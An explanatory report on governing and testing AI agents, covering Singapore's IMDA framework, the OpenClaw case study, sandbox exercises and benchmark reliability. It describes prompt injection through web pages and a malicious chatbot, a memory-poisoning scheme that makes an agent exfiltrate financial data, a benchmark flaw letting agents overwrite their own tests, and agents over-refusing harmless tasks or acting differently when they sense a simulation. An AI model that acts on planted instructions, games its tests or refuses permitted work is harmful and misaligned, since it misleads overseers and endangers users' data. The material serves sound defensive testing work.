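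Signatures have a similar weakness, because they record that someone approved the agent but not how carefully they checked it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes authorising each important action on signed evidence instead. Before an agent can release new software, for example, separate systems must confirm that the code has passed its tests, a review and a security scan. Each confirmation applies only to that request and expires. This works well for facts a computer can check, such as test results. It is less useful for the code review, since the reviewer may have approved the code after a glance.

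Montenegro (2026) objects in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* that people authorise agents to pursue goals, not to take particular actions, and that no software can later reconstruct an authorisation nobody recorded. The profile helps by recording which actions are allowed, but an agent can still combine them in ways its owners never considered. For example, the invoice agent might split a £900 bill into two payments of £450, each within its limit. A cap on the total paid per invoice would prevent this, but only if someone foresaw the problem and added one. The £10,000 daily limit restricts how much the company can lose through unforeseen combinations before staff notice.

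## How does Singapore's framework limit risk and assign responsibility?

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It extends a general AI framework from 2020, and MDDI announced it on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The revision added risk factors, advice on choosing controls and managing changes, and case studies from named companies.

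In October 2026, the government told Parliament that existing rules apply to agents and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

The framework has four dimensions: assessing and bounding the risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end-user responsibility. The technical dimension includes testing, for which IMDA launched a separate starter kit in October, as Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. Organisations are meant to revisit all four dimensions, so an anomaly in live use should prompt them to reassess the risks and limits.

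### What makes an agent risky

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and lists five factors that affect each. The examples below are condensed from IMDA's.

| Factor | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use case | Makes financial transactions | Summarises internal meetings |
| Sensitive data | Uses customers' personal data | Uses public information |
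| Access to external systems | Sends data to other companies' services | Uses only internal or sandboxed tools |
| Scope of actions | Edits a database, or operates a whole computer | Reads a database, or has a few fixed tools |
| Reversibility | Emails people outside the organisation | Schedules meetings |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Uses its own judgement at every step | Follows a set procedure |
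| Task complexity | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy to outside requests | Extracts action points from a transcript |
| Exposure to external systems | Browses the web | Searches a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain |
| Third-party operation | Comes from a vendor that discloses little | Built and run in-house |
| System complexity | Several agents make decisions and hand over tasks | One agent works through a sequence |

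External systems appear twice because they can make a failure both worse and more likely. A failure is worse if the agent leaks data by sending it to another company's service, and more likely if the agent reads web pages, which can contain hidden instructions.

Third-party operation is a less convincing entry. A buyer knows less about a vendor's agent than about its own, which makes its estimate of the likelihood of failure less certain but doesn't necessarily make failure more likely. A specialist vendor may have tested its agent far more thoroughly than a small company could test one it built itself.

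IMDA assigns no weights or scores to the factors. An agent that pays invoices by a fixed procedure is high-risk by domain but low-risk by autonomy, and the organisation has to decide which matters more. The World Economic Forum's classification has the same gap, although IMDA's paired examples make it easier to place an agent at one end of a scale.

IMDA recommends working out the specific steps an attacker could take. One technique, taint tracing, maps how untrusted data could move through the system. An analyst tracing the refund agent described earlier would follow the customer's message to the payment tool, looking for points where a false claim or hidden instruction could affect the payment.

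### Limiting the damage in advance

Once an organisation has chosen a suitable job for an agent, it can limit the agent's tools, its autonomy and how far a malfunction could spread. For example, it can run an agent that executes code in an isolated environment with little access to networks or data, and give staff a procedure for taking the agent offline.

Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. It limits their autonomy by giving each agent a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. Each agent starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and staff make all the decisions about clients. The drug company MSD instead limits where agents can operate. By default, an agent built into a vendor's software can operate only within that software, because the vendor may not have tested what it does on other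 platforms.

### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

IMDA's most detailed example of matching autonomy to risk comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent that reads each request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on three questions:

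- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can the action be undone?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores determined the tier for each type of ticket, and the tier determined what the agent may do.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user is satisfied, and closes the ticket without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
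| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix. An engineer must approve it before anything happens |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. People handle these tickets |

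The percentages come from the company, which also reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos also sells the platform it used to build the agent. The case study gives no error rate or audit results, so it shows how a company can set up tiers but not how well they work.

Some of the sorting is questionable. Dayos treats every tier 1 action as reversible, but a password reset requested by an impostor may not be. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the attacker is the one confirming. Staff can cancel the new password later, but they can't take back data the attacker has already copied. The tiers also seem to overlap, since access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, yet granting access usually means changing permissions.

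The treatment of tier 3 is the most persuasive part, because an engineer can't mistakenly approve an agent's bad security proposal if the agent has no role in security changes. Dayos plans to reconsider some tier 3 tickets as safeguards improve.

### Agent identity and permissions

Software can enforce an agent's limits only if it can identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. A central system should issue and track these identities, so that the organisation can find agents it no longer needs and remove their access.

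Permissions should cover a specific task, expire after a set time or session, and not pass from one agent to another. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If a junior clerk can't open the salary file, an agent working for the clerk shouldn't be able to either.

That rule is harder to apply when one agent works for several people with different permissions, or creates further agents to help it. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not handle either case well, because their designers mostly assumed a single user with fixed permissions.

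IMDA allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't be held to account, so the organisation also needs a record of who is responsible for that agent. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is developing something similar, an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. A member of parliament proposed a national registry in November 2026, and the government supported the aim but has not decided whether the country needs one.

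### Who is responsible for what

IMDA describes a chain of organisations from the model developer to the end user. For the invoice agent in the previous section, one company might train the model, a second might supply the platform for building agents, and a third might provide the tool that connects to the bank. A system provider assembles these parts into a finished product. The furniture maker is the deployer, and its accounts clerk is an end user.

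The furniture maker remains accountable if the agent pays a forged invoice, even if the fault lies in a model that another company built. IMDA therefore advises deployers to set terms for security, performance and data protection in their contracts. They should also ask for the technical means to supervise the agent, such as access keys with narrow permissions and logs of its tool calls. If a vendor doesn't offer these, the deployer can choose another product, build its own, or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

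This advice suits a large bank better than a small furniture maker, which probably has to accept a model developer's standard terms. IMDA sets out the duties of a deployer's own teams in some detail but doesn't do the same for model developers or toolmakers, so the deployer has to negotiate for most of what it needs. The framework also doesn't settle who is legally liable for a loss.

Inside the deployer, IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups:

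- Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, what data they may reach and how problems are escalated.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them.
- Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and try to break into the system.
- Users follow the organisation's policies, attend training and report faults.

PwC Singapore applied a similar division to a system that drafts sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for its proper use, while a risk team advises on controls. The developers maintain the system and watch for changes to the underlying model, and users must check its drafts before using them. Naming a single owner matters because four groups with overlapping duties can each assume another has dealt with a problem.

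### Structural controls and prompts

IMDA prefers structural controls to instructions in a prompt, particularly for high-risk actions. For example, if an agent must follow a set procedure, building the sequence into the software is safer than asking the agent to follow it. Structural controls are also more consistent, because a rule in the shared system applies to every user, even though users may write different instructions for the same agent.

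Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses structural controls for its payroll agent. Each month the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent never sees them and can't be tricked into revealing them. However, a mistaken payment that stays within the limits could still go through.

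Model-based safeguards, in which a language model judges an input or output, can work better when a risk is hard to define in advance. IMDA gives the example of harmful content. A list of banned words would miss a politely worded threat and might block a harmless news report, whereas a model can consider the meaning.

Many systems need both. Cyber Sierra, a compliance-software company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a client's past answers and policy documents. A second model checks whether the evidence supports each answer, which would be difficult to reduce to a rule. The agent also kept relying on expired documents, so the company labelled each document with details such as its version and expiry date, which allowed the software to select only current ones.

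To control an agent's planning, IMDA mostly suggests prompts, such as asking the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions. These prompts are a reasonable way to catch misunderstandings, because no fixed rule can determine what a user meant, but they are poor protection against an attacker who has already altered the agent's instructions. Where a limit is unreliable in this way, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

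### Reviewing changes

A small change to one part of a complex system can have large effects elsewhere. IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance what should trigger a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, worse performance, or a change in the business or the law.

The depth of the review depends on the change. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, can go through a light process. A model update or a change in autonomy may need a full governance review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require reassessing the risks immediately. This guidance fills the gap on model changes in the World Economic Forum's playbook.

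Treating prompt changes as minor is risky if the prompt contains an important limit. Deleting a sentence that tells the refund agent to check the delivery record could do more harm than switching to a new model. An organisation would do better to classify a change by the controls it affects than by the component it alters.

### Informing users and preserving skills

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their own work. Customers mainly need information, so the organisation should tell them during the interaction that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Workday, which makes human resources software, gives users of its agents factsheets that also list what the agents can't do, such as make promotion decisions.

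IMDA suggests that organisations may ask users to double-check everything an agent tells them. This is fair for an engineer who can test code, but a shop's customer can't see the records behind a refund decision. A human contact who can correct the decision is more useful to the customer.

Employees also need training in how to instruct agents and how agents commonly fail, and they need to keep their own skills. New staff often learn a job by doing its simplest tasks, which are among the first that agents take over. If nobody remembers how to do the work manually, the organisation cannot continue it when the agent breaks down. The World Economic Forum's baseline requires a procedure for staff to take over critical work, but a written procedure is of little help to people who have never practised it.

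The Dayos tiers show how this could happen. Junior engineers learn the company's systems through work such as password resets and access requests, which the agent now does. Yet tier 2 depends on engineers who know those systems well enough to spot a wrong diagnosis. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and practice to retain them. It doesn't suggest how much practice is enough, and practising on real tickets would use some of the time the agent saves.

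### Applying the framework to OpenClaw

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies all four dimensions to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025. Users instruct it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can work with files on their computers, remember earlier sessions and install "skills", which are downloadable instructions for particular tasks. It began as a hobby project with limited security controls.

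By late April 2026, the vulnerability database OpenCVE listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, more than 10 of them critical. The number is probably high partly because the software's popularity attracts people looking for flaws, and its developers have since fixed many of them. The default settings are a more basic problem. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, the agent can open any file that the user can, including those that hold its own access keys. It may also accept instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel.

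An attacker could also plant instructions in the agent's memory. One might tell it to gather all relevant data in a single place when preparing financial reports, and another to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they make the agent send the company's financial data to an outsider the next time someone asks for a report.

To limit the risks upfront, IMDA advises organisations to keep the open-source version away from critical systems and sensitive data, and to run it on a separate device or in an isolated cloud environment. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything.

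To keep humans accountable, the framework lets an agent do low-risk work alone but requires human approval for actions such as making payments, deleting critical data or sending messages on the organisation's behalf. Software should enforce this requirement wherever possible, because the agent may bypass or stop following an instruction in its prompt.

The technical controls include keeping the off-switch, network restrictions and logs where the agent can't alter them. The agent also shouldn't hold real passwords or keys. It can send requests with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with the real credential. If an attacker gets in, staff should rebuild the system from a clean copy, because planted instructions can survive a restart.

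The advice on end users is much shorter. Employers should tell them what the agent can access and do, and when it needs a person's approval.

Much of this is beyond someone who installs OpenClaw at home. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), sensibly gives individuals a shorter list of measures, including using an account without administrator rights and installing updates promptly. It reserves the more elaborate measures, such as the credential service, for organisations.

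The precautions also make OpenClaw less useful, since a personal assistant's usefulness comes largely from seeing its owner's files and messages, including sensitive ones. IMDA acknowledges this trade-off and asks users to accept the risks deliberately rather than by leaving the default settings on.

### How it differs from the World Economic Forum's approach

IMDA is more specific about how an agent fits into an organisation. It ties an agent's permissions to those of the person it works for, sorts changes by the review they need, and explains what to tell customers and how to protect employees' skills. It also suggests ways to check whether human reviewers are paying attention. Its case studies describe what named companies did, but the companies supplied the accounts themselves.

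The World Economic Forum is more specific than IMDA about how an organisation authorises an agent. IMDA asks organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but has no equivalent of the Forum's authorisation profile, phase gates or promotion gates. Both recognise that ordinary automation is sometimes the better choice, but only the Forum offers a simple test for when it is.

The two can be used together. The furniture maker could use IMDA's ten factors to choose a risk tier for its invoice agent, then record the resulting limits and approvals in the Forum's profile. It would still have to set the payment limits itself.

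## How should an agent be tested before release?

Testing an agent before release means gradually exposing it to real work and stopping if it does badly. The World Economic Forum's 2025 paper describes four stages. Testers first screen the agent's basic abilities, then run it in a sandbox that mirrors the real job, and then let it do a limited amount of live work under close supervision. The organisation releases it more widely only once it has proved reliable. IMDA recommends much the same process but doesn't number the stages.

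### From screening to release

The provider usually screens an agent for abilities such as reasoning, planning and tool use, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, consists of reported faults in open-source software that an agent has to fix. Deployers can use a bad score to reject an agent without further testing. They still need to test the remaining agents on their own work, since benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real use.

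Companies seem to agree. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore pilot in which specialist firms tested 17 generative AI applications. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark data, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications.

After sandbox testing, the agent moves to a live pilot, which IMDA suggests limiting by users, by tools or by the systems the agent can reach. GovTech did all three when it introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025. Only its own employees could use the assistants, which could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol and worked only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less data. During the pilot, GovTech began building the central logging that a wider rollout would need.

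The online shop from earlier could pilot its refund agent by having it recommend decisions for a month while staff kept making the payments. Comparing the agent's recommendations with the staff's decisions would show where the agent goes wrong before it can lose any money. For full release, the World Economic Forum also wants a defined role for human supervisors and a fallback in case the agent fails.

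Testing is difficult to divide between provider and deployer. Tests in the deployer's workplace give the most accurate evidence, as the Forum's 2025 paper acknowledges, but deployers often lack the resources to design good ones. A small shop could at least run the agent on old refund requests and compare its decisions with those staff made.

### Building a sandbox

In its playbook, the World Economic Forum asks for a sandbox that behaves like the live system but prevents irreversible actions. For the refund agent, this could be a copy of the order database and a payment tool that records refunds without sending money. The test cases should include ambiguous requests, missing information, broken tools, attacks, and situations where the agent should ask for help.

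Staff also practise pausing the agent at this stage, and the rehearsal should start with the first alert. An alert sent to someone who has left the company is as much a fault as a bad refund, but testing the agent alone would not reveal it.

Realism in a test environment matters most where the real system is unreliable. Suppose a bank's software sometimes accepts a payment instruction but times out before confirming it. An agent might assume the payment failed and send it again. A simulated payment tool that always answers promptly would never reveal this mistake. However, IMDA warns organisations to weigh realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the outside world.

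A sandbox test can also focus on one serious risk. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers staff questions from company data. The company worried that the agent would show people data they weren't authorised to see. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested this with seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered the conversation towards data those accounts weren't allowed to access. For instance, they used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the replies with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions, to see whether it would try to be helpful by correcting them.

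Test results apply only to the version tested. The playbook therefore requires deployers to record the exact configuration behind each result and keep a baseline. If the shop changes the model, it can rerun the same cases and see which now fail.

### Google and Singapore's tests of computer-use agents

Google and three Singapore agencies, CSA, GovTech and IMDA, tried much of this in a sandbox for computer-use agents. The sandbox ran for about four months from August 2025, according to CSA's *AI Agents* (2026). They chose three jobs with different levels of risk: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance.

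The website test had the clearest design. The testers planted faults, including inactive pages, filler text and links to the wrong version of a site, and the agent identified them correctly. This method is good because the testers know the right answers in advance, but it shows less about whether the agent can find faults they didn't think to plant.

In the chatbot test, the agent prompted real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment, and recorded the replies. It handled different languages and formats well, but it read the screen through screenshots, and IMDA reports that it had difficulty copying longer replies accurately. This is a serious weakness in a safety tester, because graders may end up assessing words the chatbot never produced. CSA, however, calls the agent reliable at large-scale testing, though it acknowledges that the agent makes some errors.

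The partners also built a malicious chatbot whose replies told the agent to visit other web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. This was a good test because an agent whose job is to talk to unknown chatbots will inevitably read text that strangers control.

Testers gave an agent filling out a social assistance application a mixture of relevant and irrelevant personal details to see whether it would leave out the irrelevant ones. In a significant number of cases, it included them. Its logged reasoning helped explain why. Sometimes the agent considered the details relevant, and sometimes it assumed that it had to submit everything it had. These mistakes call for different instructions, and the testers couldn't have told them apart from the finished form alone.

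Neither agency's account gives error rates for these tests. The tests are useful for finding ways an agent can fail, but a deployer can't use them to estimate how often it will fail.

### What testers measure

IMDA lists four things to test: whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, uses tools correctly and handles errors. IMDA counts asking for human approval as part of following policy, but the table lists it separately because an agent can ask too often as well as too rarely. The examples in the table are made up.

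| Measure | What testers want to know | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Did the agent get the right result? | A customer returns a £30 lamp. Does the agent refund £30, once, to the right card? |
| Adherence to policy | Did it follow the organisation's rules? | Does it refuse a late return even if the customer pleads? |
| Tool use | Did it call the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order? | Does it look up the order before it calls the payment tool? |
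| Robustness | Can it handle errors and unusual cases? | If the order database is down, does it wait or does it guess? |
| Escalation | Does it involve a person when it should, and only then? | Does it pass an £80 refund to staff and handle a £20 one itself? |

A single score for escalation can mislead. Suppose 20 out of 100 test cases need a person. An agent that escalates ten of them and handles everything else makes the right choice 90% of the time, but it misses half of the cases that need a person. An agent that escalates all 100 misses none, but it doesn't reduce anyone's workload. Testers should therefore report missed and unnecessary escalations separately.

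The World Economic Forum adds speed, types of error and users' trust to the list. Measuring trust alone is less informative than checking whether users trust the agent when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, because users may trust a confident agent more than they should.

### How testers score a run

When a task has a definite result, a program can compare the final state of the environment with the correct one. For example, after a test refund, the program can check that the database contains exactly one payment of £30 to the right card. This method takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't assess the steps the agent took. An agent that skips the identity check with an honest customer leaves the same payment record as one that does the check. The method can also fail an agent that finds a different but acceptable solution.

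Reading the trajectory would reveal the skipped check. IMDA suggests using fixed rules to check structured parts, such as tool calls, and people or models to assess the agent's reasoning. Someone also has to review the whole run, because individually reasonable steps can add up to something unacceptable. Trajectories can be very long, though, and there may be several good ways to do a job.

To test a customer-service agent, another language model can play the customer, which makes it possible to run thousands of conversations cheaply. But the simulated customer may be more patient than a real one, or it may stop following its assigned story halfway through, and its mistake will then be scored as the agent's failure.

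Human graders understand context best, but they are slow and don't always agree. Before graders in the joint exercise described below could mark answers consistently, they had to settle questions like whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

A model acting as judge is faster and can handle open-ended answers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) warns that such judges may favour longer answers, change their verdicts between runs, and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. It recommends that human experts check a sample.

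The refund agent probably needs a mixture of checks. A program can check the payment, and a rule can confirm that the agent looked up the order first. A model can flag suspicious conversations for staff to read. Staff should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to find out what the model misses.

### A joint test by AI safety institutes

Some of the best evidence on how far a tester can rely on a model as judge comes from a joint exercise on agents run by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced the exercise that July. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the Commission. Their main aim was to improve testing methods, and they didn't name the models.

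In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were vague or carried a risk that the user hadn't noticed, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

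Two models attempted the tasks with simulated tools, and people and two other models judged the trajectories. The human judges found that the larger of the tested models passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 46%. The smaller one averaged about 23%. Some pass rates reached 99% in the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation without tools, but that exercise used different models and topics.

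These numbers make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in one of these ways. The pass rate is also a share of all tasks, including any that the graders couldn't assess. A 46% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 54%. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task, which would help, but harmful actions and technical failures need separate counts as well.

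The judges' results are more worrying. The better judge disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a judge identified that the agent had started a harmful task but still classed its response as an outright refusal.

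A judge that is wrong about 15% of cases can't establish that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, because the judge's errors are far more common than those failures. The exercise included many borderline tasks, and newer judges may do better, especially on simple questions. Deployers should still measure a judge's error rate on their own cases before relying on its verdicts.

The simulated tools also caused problems. A mock search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub didn't accept the site's usual search commands, so agents that used them correctly got errors. Some agents noticed they were in a simulation. One went along with creating a fake identity for a social security application, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is hard to know whether that agent would have done the same with a real application.

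Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes another joint exercise, which used tasks and tools designed to be closer to real deployments. Two parties tested the same problem with different technical set-ups, so each could check the other's methods.

### The arithmetic of reliability

An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten is much less likely to succeed on several runs in a row. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that k runs all succeed is p^k. With p = 0.9, that is 0.81 for two runs and about 0.43 for eight.

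Yao and colleagues introduced this measure, known as pass^k, in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with p = 0.6 has a pass@8 of 99.9% but a pass^8 of 1.7%. Pass@8 is relevant if someone can try eight pieces of code and keep one that works. A shop that handles eight refund requests should look at pass^8, because it needs all eight to be right.

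The same calculation applies to the steps within a task, if one bad step is enough to ruin it:

| Chance of success each time | All 8 succeed | All 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 92% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 50-step task only about 61% of the time if it never corrects its mistakes. If it repairs half of them before they do damage, its success rate rises to about 78%, the same as if each step were 99.5% reliable.

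An average success rate can hide different patterns of failure. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of refund, while another always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but if testers run each kind eight times, the first agent succeeds all eight times on about 43% of the kinds and the second on 90%. The second agent is easier to manage, because a shop can send the tenth kind to staff. Testers can distinguish the two agents only if they repeat the same tasks.

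Such inconsistency was common in the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, in which two open models each attempted 79 hacking puzzles ten times. Seah and colleagues report that one model solved 39 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other did so on 45. A single attempt at each puzzle would have given little evidence of which ones the models could reliably solve. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell during the first five attempts and then levelled off.

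Five attempts may be enough to estimate an average, but detecting rare failures takes far more. If an agent has a failure rate f, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. This is the 3/n rule used earlier for the invoice agent, and it again assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

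### Are newer agents more reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set excluded tasks in which other researchers had found errors.

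Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used the results to calculate twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

One of the twelve metrics measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts scores (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the metric means little without the success rate.

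Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost zero on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which is a reason not to score a trajectory against one exact sequence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

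The agents coped well with broken tools, but many struggled with simple changes in wording. This matters for the shop because its customers will phrase the same request in many ways. A test set written by one employee would probably miss the problem.

Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't show which tasks to check. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at it. A deployer therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's stated confidence to trigger human review. A fixed rule, such as sending every refund above £50 to staff, works regardless of how confident the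 agent is.

On safety, the newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. That was the right decision, and deployers could follow it by setting a separate limit on serious failures.

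The evidence is still limited to two benchmarks, with only one way of connecting the models to tools on each, and a model judged the safety violations. A company's own agent could be more or less reliable than those tested, but any deployer can apply the method by repeating and rewording its own test cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the sandbox, with higher minimums for agents that work without human review.

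### Singapore's starter kits

Singapore has two guides to this kind of testing. One is a voluntary kit for applications built on language models, which IMDA published in January 2026. It covers five risks: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts. Testers identify the relevant risks, set pass marks, run the tests and assess the results. They test the application's components as well as its final output, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, an assistant might retrieve the wrong document but still answer correctly, and the same fault could produce a wrong answer next time.

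The Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability followed on 14 October 2026. Its four-step process includes identifying risks and designing tests, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. The tests cover which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes, Chee reports. These checks are the main addition that agents require, because the January kit concentrates on applications that produce text.

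The January kit is one of the few guides that specify a test size. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sizes are sensible for finding common problems but give weak assurance about rare ones. Fifty clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6%, and 200 with one as high as about 1.5%. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a week for a shop could pass a 200-prompt test without a failure and still make about 15 mistakes a week.

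By the formula above, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 given in a footnote in the kit. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure would be only 63%. The correction strengthens IMDA's point that brute force is impractical for rare failures. IMDA recommends adding red teaming, in which people or software actively search for weaknesses. Red teaming can find a rare failure much sooner than random testing, but it doesn't show how often that failure would occur in ordinary use.

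Like the World Economic Forum, IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark, which is hard for a small deployer with no testing staff. Outside testers may help, and IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on the day it launched the agent kit, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). An accredited firm could, for example, measure how often the shop's agent pays a refund that isn't due.

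## How well do tests predict what an agent does in real use?

Suppose an accredited firm runs the shop's refund agent through 1,000 test cases and reports that the agent paid two refunds that weren't due. The World Economic Forum and IMDA would both treat a good result in a realistic test as a reason to release the agent more widely. But the test may have scored some runs wrongly, the cases may differ from real customers' requests, or the agent may act differently in a test than in real use.

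### When the score is wrong

The evidence on scoring is the strongest, because many benchmarks are public and other researchers can examine them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 17 widely used benchmarks to develop a checklist, then applied it to ten of them. Seven had scoring methods that could pass bad work or fail good work. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill, or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in how they reported results.

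In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The scoring program counts these tasks as passed if the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

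Zhu and colleagues found other faults that distorted scores by 28 percentage points or more:

| Benchmark | Task | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Write software features | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | An agent could score 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Overstates correct programs by about 31 percentage points |
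| CVE-Bench, before repairs | Attack web applications | The scoring program counts an attack command that appears in a log, even if it never ran | Overstates success by about 33 points |
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Use a web browser | Websites changed after the benchmark came out, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Understates one agent's success by 28 points |

The OSWorld fault makes an agent look worse than it is. It also means a test can be accurate when released and inaccurate a year later, even if no one has edited it.

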